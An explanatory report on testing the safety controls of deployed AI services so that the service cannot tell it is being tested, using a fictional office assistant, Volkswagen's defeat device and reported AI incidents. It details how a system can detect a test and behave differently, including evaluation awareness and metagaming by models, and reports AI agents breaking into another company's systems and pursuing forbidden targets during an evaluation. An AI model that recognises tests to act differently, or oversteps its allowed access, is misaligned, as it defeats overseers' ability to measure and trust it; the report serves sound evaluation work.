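# Testing the safety controls of deployed AI systems without revealing the test

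## What a safety control is, and what it means for a system to know it is being tested

A safety control is any part of a deployed AI service that exists to prevent, block, limit or report harmful use or behaviour. Examples include filters that scan messages, checks on what an AI system may do with a user's files, account suspensions, and the refusals that developers train into the model. The term is a little wider than "misuse safeguards", which the British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Safety controls also guard against harm that no user asked for, such as an AI agent deleting data it had no instruction to touch.

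Developers and outside evaluators test these controls by sending requests that the controls should stop and counting how many get through. The count is misleading if the service treats the tester's requests differently from everyone else's, much as some car engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by sending tests along the same route as ordinary requests, from an account that the operator has isolated from real customers.

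A tenant is a customer or account whose data and activity a shared service keeps separate from those of others. A test tenant is one the operator creates for testing. The production system serves it, but its data stay separate from real users' data. A special evaluation mode is any setting, flag, build or exemption that makes a system handle test requests differently from ordinary ones.

### One request, from entry point to review

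Marlow is a fictional AI assistant for small offices. It answers questions, reads files the customer has connected and sends email from the customer's account. Suppose a user asks Marlow to email every supplier on the office's list a fake notice from the supplier's bank asking for a password. Marlow should block this request. The request passes through the following components in order.

| Component | What it decides | Information it has |
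|---|---|---|
| Public entry point | Whether to accept the connection | Network address, size and frequency of requests |
| Login | Which account is asking, and what that account may use | Credentials and the account record |
| Input classifier | Whether the prompt may go on to the model | The text of the prompt |
| Model | Whether to comply, and how | The conversation, the operator's instructions, any file it opens |
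| Tool-permission check | Whether a proposed action may run | The tool, the details of the action, the user's permissions |
| Output classifier | Whether the reply may reach the user | The reply, and in some designs the prompt as well |
| Account-level enforcement | Whether to warn, restrict or suspend the account | Flags and activity across many requests |
| Human review | Whether an alert is correct, and what to do about it | Flagged material, as far as privacy rules allow |

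A classifier here is a model whose only job is to sort text into categories such as "fraud" or "acceptable". Marlow's input classifier reads only the prompt, so it cannot detect the wording about the bank if that wording is in a file. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving a classifier more information. They compared a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate per query, though the ratio is uncertain because it relies on only two findings for the exchange classifier.

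The model comes next, and whether it refuses may depend on more than the wording of the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the service can add text to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to steer the model's reply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards around its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. The model could therefore refuse one Marlow customer and write the email for another who made the same request.

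If the model does comply, it proposes to send forty emails. The tool-permission check confirms that this user may send email and allows all forty, because nothing in its input concerns fraud. The output classifier then blocks the model's closing message to the user, too late to protect the suppliers. Real services have this timing problem too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions while the agent works, and acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

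Account-level enforcement works from a longer record. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find misuse that is visible only in aggregate. Human reviewers at the end of the process may have much less to read. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related requests but gives OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of activity, without the prompts or replies. Marlow's reviewer might likewise have to decide based only on "suspected phishing, forty messages".

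That decision is part of the control, so a test that leaves out the people who make it does not test the whole control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, during OpenAI's own training and evaluation runs, staff alerted to a likely violation of a critical security boundary must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

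### The number an evaluator wants

The production request path is the sequence of components that an ordinary user's request passes through, from the public entry point to the response and later review. For Marlow, the path includes everything in the table. A service may have several such paths. OpenAI applies its monitor for unauthorised actions to Astra in ChatGPT and in some of its programming interfaces, but not in the Chat Completions interface. A test through Chat Completions would therefore provide no information about that monitor.

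The miss rate is the share of requests a control should have stopped but did not:

$$m = \frac{\text{harmful requests that got through}}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

An evaluator wants to know m for ordinary traffic. If Marlow's customers send 1,000 fraudulent requests in a month and 80 get through every control, the miss rate of the path is 8%. The operator can't calculate this rate from its flags, because the 80 missed requests raised none. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on production traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of it. This is good evidence that the system would seldom interrupt legitimate users, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests were in the other 99.95%.

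Checking a random sample of unflagged traffic can reveal some of a control's misses. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the agent activity that passes its initial screening to further review. Any misses found this way are real, but the further review also misses some cases, so the sample gives only a lower bound on the initial screening's miss rate.

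An evaluator therefore tests Marlow deliberately, sending it 200 fraudulent requests and using the proportion that get through as an estimate of m. For the estimate to be accurate, the requests have to resemble what real fraudsters send. OpenAI, for example, built its own benchmarks around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Even if the requests are perfectly selected, the estimate will be wrong if Marlow handles them differently because they are tests.

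The size of that error is easy to write down. Suppose Marlow gives special handling to a share d of the test requests, and that the miss rate under this handling is m′. On average the test result will be

$$(1-d)\,m + d\,m'$$

which differs from the true miss rate by d(m′ − m). If the true rate is 8%, special handling brings it down to 2%, and every test request gets that handling, the evaluator will report about 2%. Sending ten times as many requests narrows the scatter around 2% and does nothing about the gap to 8%.

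Testing each control separately and combining the results is not a safe substitute for testing the full path either, because the controls may fail on the same requests. Suppose the input classifier misses 20% of fraudulent requests and the model fails to refuse 10%. If these failures are independent, the two controls together miss 2%. If every request that fools the model also fools the classifier, they miss 10%. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike. A test of the full path can show whether this separation has worked.

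### Three ways to "know"

In this report, a service "knows" that a request is a test if that fact can change how the service's code, model or staff handle the request.

A system's code can make it behave differently during a test. Marlow's engineers attach a test marker to the evaluator's requests, a label that lets the operator separate the data and effects of tests from those of customers. They reasonably want to keep test traffic off the invoices. Months later, a colleague changes account-level enforcement to skip suspension wherever the marker is present, because the nightly tests keep locking their own account. Marlow now has a special evaluation mode that nobody intended to build, and its tests can no longer show whether it suspends fraudsters.

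A model can recognise a test without an explicit marker. Suppose the evaluator connects an empty mailbox and a supplier list with entries such as "Test Supplier 1". The model infers from these details that the request is a safety exercise and refuses to write the email, although it would have written it for an office with four years of correspondence. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions the test or acts differently because of it. OpenAI researchers introduced the related term metagaming for a model's reasoning about how it is graded or overseen, rather than about the task itself.

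*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. This awareness doesn't always make a model look better. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI reports that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which the company found somewhat surprising. An evaluator who suspects evaluation awareness therefore can't assume that the true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

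Staff are the remaining way a test can become known. Suppose Marlow's head of security tells the reviewers that a test will run on Tuesday. They might open every alert that day within minutes instead of the usual half a day. Or one of them might close an alert about a real customer as "probably the exercise", in which case the test has weakened the control it was supposed to measure. Automated reviewers can use such background knowledge too. NDTV Profit reports that the investigating agent in OpenAI's monitoring system can check the purpose of an evaluation. This is sensible for sorting internal alerts, but it would spoil a test of how the agent responds to an unannounced incident.

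Closing one route leaves the others open. If Marlow's engineers delete the control code that reads the marker, the model can still recognise "Test Supplier 1", and the reviewers still know the test is on Tuesday. If the evaluator then fills the mailbox with plausible mail, the reviewers still know the date. If the exemption from suspension stays in the code, the test account remains open even if nobody tells the reviewers about the test and the mailbox is convincing. Asking the model whether it noticed a test reveals little, because the model never receives the code that contains the exemption.

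The routes can also overlap. In one biology evaluation of Astra, the model had to identify which candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a software setting whose name contained "single_true". The name leaked a hint about the answer, but a test marker could reach a model through the same kind of accident.

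Some controls are less easily affected by signs of a test than others. Marlow's tool-permission check is a list of rules and can't infer a test from clues such as an empty mailbox, so only a marker or a setting can change its result. A human reviewer may hear about the test beforehand, and may also become suspicious on seeing a name like "Test Supplier 1".

### Testing the controls and testing the model without them

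Evaluators measure a miss rate with the service's controls on. They also need to find out what the model could do for a user without those controls, so they deliberately remove them. The AI Security Institute evaluates both safeguards and capabilities, and treats the two kinds of evaluation as distinct work.

Testers can remove some of a system's safety controls and leave others in place. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's capabilities with the production classifiers off, to draw out as much of the model's ability as possible. The model itself could still refuse questions, so SecureBio also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals on biology, and excluded refused questions from some of the ordinary version's scores.

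The gap between the two kinds of result can be large. One of OpenAI's benchmarks tests whether a model can produce proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a given software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with default access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems. Using the 2.4% as a measure of ability would understate it by a factor of nearly forty, and the 92% doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get.

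Evaluators may also remove controls to learn what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that offered models similar temptations. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, pursued the forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and OpenAI notes that this figure does not describe normal production use. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. The 56% figure is not evidence for or against that belief, because the model was tested without production safeguards.

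Leaving the controls on also has a drawback, since safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next, as OpenAI points out. Marlow's operator therefore has reason to run both tests. Suppose the model writes the fraudulent email in 70 of 100 attempts with every other control removed, while 8 of 100 attempts succeed on the production request path. The operator can tell from the first result how heavily Marlow depends on its classifiers and permission checks. The second result is an estimate of how often a fraudster with an ordinary account would succeed, but only if the system treated the evaluator's account like any other.

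## Special evaluation modes and how they change the result

Operators usually have practical reasons for treating an evaluator's account differently from a customer's. Marlow's engineers, for example, don't want fake bank notices to reach real suppliers or the nightly tests to lock the test account. The table lists the common forms of special handling.

| Form | What Marlow's engineers might do | What the test can't measure |
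|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | Set a flag that sends test prompts past the input classifier | Whether the classifier would have stopped them |
| Dry run | Record "would block" and let the request continue | Whether a block takes effect, and whether it does so in time |
| Exempted account | Keep the test account open however many alerts it raises | Whether and when Marlow suspends a fraudster |
| Raised rate limit | Allow the evaluator 2,000 requests a day where customers get 20 | How much the ordinary limit slows an attacker |
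| Stubbed tool | Replace the email tool with a stand-in that always reports success | Anything the real tool or the mail server would have refused |
| Different model or system prompt | Test next month's model, or add an extra safety instruction | How the model that customers use behaves |

### Which way the result moves

These forms can distort the result in either direction. Skipping the input classifier can only let more fraudulent requests through, so it makes Marlow look worse than it is. Adding "take special care with requests about suppliers" to the system prompt probably makes the model refuse more often, which makes Marlow look better than it is. Telling the model in the prompt that it is taking a test could have either effect.

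A dry run lets engineers see how often a new control would act before they let it interrupt customers. Cunningham and colleagues did this by running their classifiers in the background on production traffic. The log records what the control decided, but not whether the decision would have helped anyone. For Marlow's phishing request, the output classifier's log would read "would block", and the evaluator would count this as a success even though the block would have come too late to protect any of the suppliers.

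An exempted account can leave the miss rate correct and still give a misleading picture of the harm one customer could do. Suppose Marlow suspends an account at its fifth alert, and each fraudulent request independently has a 92% chance of raising one. Before the suspension, an ordinary fraudster would on average get

$$5 \times \frac{0.08}{0.92} \approx 0.4$$

requests through. An evaluator with an exempted account sends all 200 requests and gets about 16 through. The miss rate per request is 8% in both cases. But if account suspension stopped working last month, a fraudster could also get 16 through, and the evaluator's result would be exactly the same as before.

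Raising the evaluator's rate limit also changes the result. If an attack works once in 200 tries, a customer limited to 20 requests a day has about a 10% chance of succeeding each day, while an evaluator allowed 2,000 is almost certain to succeed. Reporting that the evaluator succeeded within a day would therefore overstate the danger from one account, though it would be about right for an attacker who controls a hundred accounts.

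Stubbed tools can make Marlow look less safe or safer than it is. If Marlow's real mail server refuses to send one message to more than 30 recipients, a stub that accepts any number hides that control. If an engineer wrote a permission check into the stub but forgot to add it to the real tool, the test results will reflect a control that is missing when customers use Marlow.

### Deception, accident and convenience

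The formula for the error, d(m′ − m), has no term for motive, but motive affects how easily an evaluator can find the special mode and what the operator should do about it.

A deceptive mode is meant to make the test result look better than ordinary service. An operator hoping to sell Marlow to a bank might secretly give the bank's auditors a stricter classifier than any customer gets. An accidental mode is one that nobody intended, like the exemption from suspension that resulted from Marlow's billing marker. It isn't deliberately hidden, but nobody is looking for it. A convenience mode has an open purpose, such as keeping test emails away from real suppliers. It misleads only when someone treats its result as a measurement of ordinary service, which happens easily once the number has been copied from the engineers' notes into a sales presentation.

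It can be hard to tell whether a change was meant to defeat a test. *How They Did It*, a study by Contag, Li and colleagues of software that cheats emissions tests, describes how General Motors dealt with stalling in its 1991 to 1995 Cadillacs by making the fuel mixture richer whenever the air conditioning was on. This also pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limit, but official tests at the time were run with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. An engineer could have made the change only to prevent stalling, and it would still have defeated the test.

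US regulations avoid such questions by defining a "defeat device" by its effect, without mentioning intent. A defeat device makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions, such as for protecting the engine from damage and for conditions that the official test substantially includes.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory

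Volkswagen acted deliberately, and researchers have since reconstructed its software in detail. The case is especially relevant to AI services because the software had to infer from ordinary measurements that a test was under way, without being sent a test marker.

Regulators tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car followed a published speed profile. One of the main American profiles lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the profile lets an independent laboratory repeat the test fairly, but it also shows manufacturers exactly what a test looks like.

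Contag and colleagues worked out the detection method from the software of the engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel injection and exhaust treatment, and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. The software stored its conclusion in a single variable, which the documents call the "acoustic condition". A value of 1 meant a test and 0 meant normal driving. The procedure was as follows:

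1. When the engine started, the software set the variable to 1 if air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within certain limits. In the version the researchers describe, the temperature limits ran from −50 to 140 °C, so almost any start qualified.
2. As the car moved, the software tracked the distance d it had covered and the time t since it first passed a set speed.
3. It compared d with as many as seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave the least and greatest distance allowed at time t, and several pairs closely matched a known official test.
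4. If d fell outside the range for one pair, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out all seven, it changed the variable to 0.

Other conditions, such as the number of engine revolutions since the engine started, could also end the test setting. The curves first appear in software from May 2007, and later versions contained more.

The software kept the car in its clean setting by default and left it only when the drive no longer fitted any known test, so it never had to identify a test with certainty. Its mistakes kept some customers' cars running cleanly for longer than necessary, which did Volkswagen little harm. Similarly, an AI service that became stricter whenever a request might be a test could be strict during nearly every test, though it would also refuse some requests unnecessarily.

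Once the variable was 0, the engine could switch to different settings for fuel injection and for exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out a filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, not the required 120,000. Volkswagen therefore had a commercial reason to reduce the load on the filter when no regulator was measuring. The researchers found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 versions of the control unit's software they examined. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the control unit, had created the device and that Volkswagen had enabled it.

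The evidence against Volkswagen came from driving the cars on roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes varied routes in California and one trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways. The team also tested two of the cars on a dynamometer. In slides about the project, Thiruvengadam (2019) identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. He says the award for the work was about $69,000 and that serendipity played a major role.

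The results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed. The other emitted 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The engineers could get this result without knowing how the detection worked, because they drove in ways that matched no official test.

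Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that its 2.0-litre diesel cars had a defeat device, according to a letter the California Air Resources Board sent the company (CARB, 2015). On 18 September the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation covering model years 2009 to 2015. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts these cars' emissions at up to 40 times the standard. A week after the notice, the agency announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its routine oversight.

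California's regulators also ran an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg through driving cycles that differed from the official ones, and found defeat devices in these 3.0-litre cars too. The EPA's second notice, on 2 November, alleged emissions of up to nine times the standard. The two groups totalled about 590,000 vehicles in the United States. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

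Europe had begun preparing on-road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was adding on-road measurement to the approval process. *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times* (Zemo, 2017) reports an ICCT finding that modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the Euro 6 limit. The European on-road procedure, called Real Driving Emissions, took effect in stages from 2017. ICCT later reviewed diesel cars built before then and found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, which it took to indicate the likely use of defeat devices.

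High emissions on the road can have causes other than deception. The ICCT's list includes engine calibration, broken equipment, poor maintenance, tampering by owners and inadequate test procedures. Similarly, if a test account and an ordinary account get different results from Marlow, an evaluator has reason to inspect the code and settings, but can't tell from the difference alone whether anyone intended it.

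Special handling can also be much simpler than Volkswagen's. In the Fiat 500X's software, Contag and colleagues found a timer that made the car clean one of its catalysts less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. They say this amounts to a defeat device, although Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test. An AI service could acquire something similar by accident. If Marlow's input classifier reads only the first 20 messages of a conversation and evaluators always test with shorter conversations, none of their tests will detect that the classifier ignores later messages.

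### Inputs that systems are built to recognise

Antivirus companies, like AI developers today, needed a way to let customers check a safety control without giving them something dangerous. They solved this with the EICAR test file, a harmless string of 68 characters that nearly all traditional antivirus programs flag. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* attributes it to two groups of antivirus researchers, the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR) and the Computer Antivirus Research Organization. The string uses only ordinary keyboard characters, so a helpdesk worker could dictate it to a customer over the telephone.

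*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, calls the test file an installation check. If the program responds, the customer learns that it is active, what its warning looks like and whether the warning reaches the system administrator. This does not show that the program can detect a real virus. A scanner with no information about real viruses could pass by checking only that the file begins with the agreed string, is no longer than 128 bytes and has nothing but blank characters after the string. Abrams (1999) had already warned users not to draw conclusions that the file could not support.

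A recognisable test input can also create a weakness. EICAR's original definition of its antivirus test file required only that a file start with the EICAR string. A computer worm called Bat/Bwg.a@MM started with the string and then ran malicious code, and many antivirus products misreported it as the test file. EICAR tightened the definition in 2003 to exclude such files.

Test inputs can distort products as well as results. Some testers compared antivirus programs using a simulator that produced imitation viruses. The imitations were not viruses, so a program had no good reason to flag them, but programs that ignored them lost marks. Vendors therefore added detection for them, which could raise a product's score without protecting its users from anything new.

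Anthropic offered developers something like the EICAR file for a time. In September 2025, its *Handle streaming refusals* included a special string that developers could send as a prompt to test how their applications handled a refusal. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* did not contain the string, and neither does Anthropic's current documentation. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, notes that as of May 2026 the string no longer triggered refusals. He also explains that, while it worked, anyone who could insert it into text the model read could interrupt the service.

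While the string worked, a developer could use it to check that an application noticed a refusal, cleared the conversation and showed the user a suitable message. It didn't test whether Anthropic's classifiers would catch a request for malware. When a classifier intervenes, the response carries a code that software can detect, but when the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. An application could therefore handle the test string correctly and still pass along the model's own refusals as answers.

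Phishing simulations have a similar limitation. A company sends its employees fake phishing emails and counts how many people click on the link. Administrators commonly exempt these emails from the mail filter, which might otherwise stop them. The result therefore measures how employees respond to phishing that reaches them, but not how well the filter works. Suppose 10% of employees click in the simulation, and the filter would stop 90% of similar messages from a real attacker. Only about 1% of the attacker's messages would then lead to a click, or somewhat more if the messages that get past the filter are also the most convincing to people.

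### When a different model takes the test

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version of Maverick optimised for conversation, which differed from the version it released for download. The released version placed around 32nd when LMArena later ranked it. Meta's announcement did mention that the leaderboard score belonged to an experimental version, but a developer who chose Maverick for its ranking would have downloaded a different model that ranked much lower.

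The model can also change during ordinary service. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the difficulties independent evaluators had with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own applications, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts. Flagged prompts sent through the programming interface produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on a similar fallback.

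Vals AI, a company that tests models, published results for both arrangements. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Each score reflects what users would get under that arrangement, but neither measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the first includes correct answers from Opus 4.8 and the second counts unanswered questions as wrong. In the company's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who read only the average would hardly notice it.

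Evaluators can find out which model answered, but the answer itself may not show it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the programming interface identifies the responding model and normally marks the point where one model takes over from another. After a fallback, however, the service can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour, without marking them. An evaluator who counts only the marks would attribute these answers to the wrong model.

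For a time, Fable 5 also had a safeguard, invisible to users, that limited its effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models. The policy drew strong criticism. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised and announced that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded. Before this change, an evaluator could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best.

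Customers encountered these safeguards too, so they were not special evaluation modes. But switching the fallback on or off for a test affects the result, and it creates a special evaluation mode if customers have the opposite setting.

### When a special mode is the right choice

Testing a model with its safeguards off is sometimes the only way to learn what it could do if they failed. OpenAI's exploit benchmark showed how much of Astra's ability default access can hide. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score obtained without the classifiers describes a version of the model that the public can't use.

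Special modes also make tests repeatable. Suppose Marlow's miss rate falls from 8% to 5% in the week that engineers install a new classifier. If the model, the system prompt and the contents of the test mailbox also changed that week, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the classifier. Freezing everything else isolates the classifier's effect, but it means testing a version of Marlow that customers may no longer have. Emissions regulators face the same choice. A laboratory test lets them compare two cars under equal conditions, while a road test includes hills and weather that no published speed profile covers. The European Union kept its laboratory test when it added a road test.

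Preventing harm is often reason enough to use a special evaluation mode. A test of whether Marlow would email a fake bank notice to forty suppliers should not send it to forty real businesses. The evaluator can replace the email tool with a stub, which is less realistic, or keep the real tool and redirect every message to mailboxes the evaluator owns. The second option takes more work but keeps the mail server's own limits in the test.

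Anyone who publishes a result from a special mode needs to describe the mode well enough for a reader to judge what the number covers. Car regulation offers a model for this. ICCT (2016) explains that manufacturers applying for approval in the United States must give the EPA a list of all auxiliary emission control devices, the mechanisms that adjust a car's emission controls. The list must include a justification for each device and the measurements that activate it. For an AI service, an equivalent description would cover:

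- the version of the model and the system prompt, and whether customers had the same ones on the day of the test;
- which controls were on, which were off and which only recorded their decisions;
- any exemptions or raised limits on the test account;
- which tools were stubs;
- how the evaluator counted refusals and answers from a substitute model;
- what activates each special mode, and why the operator has it.

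For Marlow, the description might read: "16 of 200 fraudulent requests got through. The model and classifiers were those in production on 4 May. The account was exempt from suspension, and the email tool was a stub." A reader could use the 8% rate to estimate how often a single request gets past the model and the classifiers, but would know not to treat it as evidence about account suspension or the mail server.

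Such a list contains only what the operator knows about and chooses to disclose. Marlow's engineers would have left out the exemption their billing marker caused, because none of them knew it existed. Volkswagen sold cars with the hidden software while it was subject to the American disclosure rule. An evaluator can look for undisclosed modes with a parity test, sending the same requests from the test tenant and an ordinary account and comparing the results.

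## Sending tests through the production request path

If the evaluator uses the production request path from the start and checks the result somewhere Marlow doesn't control, there will be fewer differences for a parity test to find.

### The procedure

For the fake bank notice, a test of Marlow would run as follows:

1. Choose the control and define a miss. Here the evaluator tests the whole path and counts a miss when the notice arrives in a mailbox that stands in for a supplier's. A test of account suspension needs another definition, such as an account that is still open an hour after its fifth alert. The evaluator writes the definition down before sending anything, including how to count error messages, partial refusals and answers from a substitute model.
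2. Enter where customers enter. The evaluator signs up on the public website and sends requests over the public internet, with an ordinary password, ordinary permissions and the ordinary rate limit. Marlow's office network won't do, because the entry point may trust it. The account belongs to a test tenant.
3. Let the service choose the server and the model version. The evaluator asks for neither, but writes down whatever version the response identifies.
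4. Record the outcome outside the path, using mailboxes and a clock that belong to the evaluator. Marlow's own logs help to find the cause of a miss, but a fault that disables a control may also disable its log.
5. Repeat the test on a schedule, at different hours of the day and after every change to the service.

If Marlow's email tool has broken down, none of the 200 notices will arrive and the miss rate will appear to be zero. To catch this, the evaluator mixes in harmless messages, such as a change of opening hours, and discards any batch in which they don't arrive.

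### Faults that component tests don't reach

Suppose Marlow's engineers test the input classifier every week by sending it labelled prompts directly, and it catches 80% of the fraudulent ones. At least three kinds of fault could weaken the live service without changing that result.

The classifier may be missing from one route. Suppose Marlow launches a phone app that connects through a new gateway, and the engineers forget to make the gateway call the classifier. The classifier is as accurate as before, but it never receives text from the app. An evaluator can see the resulting rise in the miss rate by testing through the app, but not by testing only through the website.

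Anthropic had a fault of this kind from May 2025 to April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have found the gap by reading the classifiers' records.

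Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. A Russian-language article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), adds that the company found no clear malicious use but now thinks it is more likely to have other undiscovered problems.

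Tests through Anthropic's public interface would not have revealed this gap, because it was on a different route. An evaluator needs a list of every route to the model, including those for contractors and staff. That list can be incomplete. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

The live service may also use the wrong threshold. Many classifiers produce a score, and a separate setting determines how high that score must be before the service blocks the text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety report on a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user, describes a classifier that identifies conversations about biology. OpenAI chose a threshold meant to catch at least 95% of them, and measured 96%. That figure applies only while the live service uses the same threshold. Suppose Marlow's scores run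 from 0 to 1 and the right threshold is 0.5. If a colleague enters 50 in the production settings, meaning 50%, Marlow will never block anything, but a weekly test that uses its own copy of the setting will still show 80%.

The remaining fault is a time-out that lets requests through. Marlow waits 300 milliseconds for the classifier and then passes the request to the model anyway, because the engineers didn't want a slow classifier to interrupt customers. On a quiet test server the classifier always answers in time. On Monday mornings it is late for 10% of requests, and its effective miss rate becomes

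$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.28$$

instead of 0.20. A test at three in the morning would not find this, which is one reason to vary the hour. OpenAI lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages of ChatGPT Agent's biology monitor. If that is the share of requests for which the monitor gives an answer, up to one request in a thousand still depends on what the service does without one.

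The model's own refusals can hide all three faults. If the evaluator sends only requests for help with blatant fraud, the model may refuse nearly all of them, and the results will look much the same with or without the classifier. The test set should therefore include requests that the model is known to answer and the classifier is known to stop. If one of these gets through, something on the path is wrong, and the engineers have to test the components one by one to find the fault.

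### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company's evaluations didn't detect the decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own interface. Two customers who send the same prompt may therefore reach different kinds of machines.

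From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests among servers unintentionally made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

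The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third arose when new code triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, and the model sometimes chose its next word from the wrong candidates. Whether this fault appeared depended on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on. An engineer who turned them on to investigate was, in effect, testing in a special evaluation mode.

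Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releasing changes to a small group first. The company says its evaluations failed because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints from users eventually prompted the investigation. Anthropic then decided to develop more sensitive evaluations and run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the misrouting.

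These faults affected the quality of answers, and Anthropic doesn't report that any safety control failed. But a control could fail in the same pattern. Suppose that a share s of Marlow's requests goes to servers with no working controls, while the rest keep the usual miss rate of 8%. The overall miss rate is then

$$s + (1-s)\times 0.08$$

which is 8.7% when s is 0.8%, and 22.7% when s is 16%. Out of 200 test requests, about 17 would get through at first, compared with the usual 16, and nobody would notice. In the worst hour about 45 would get through.

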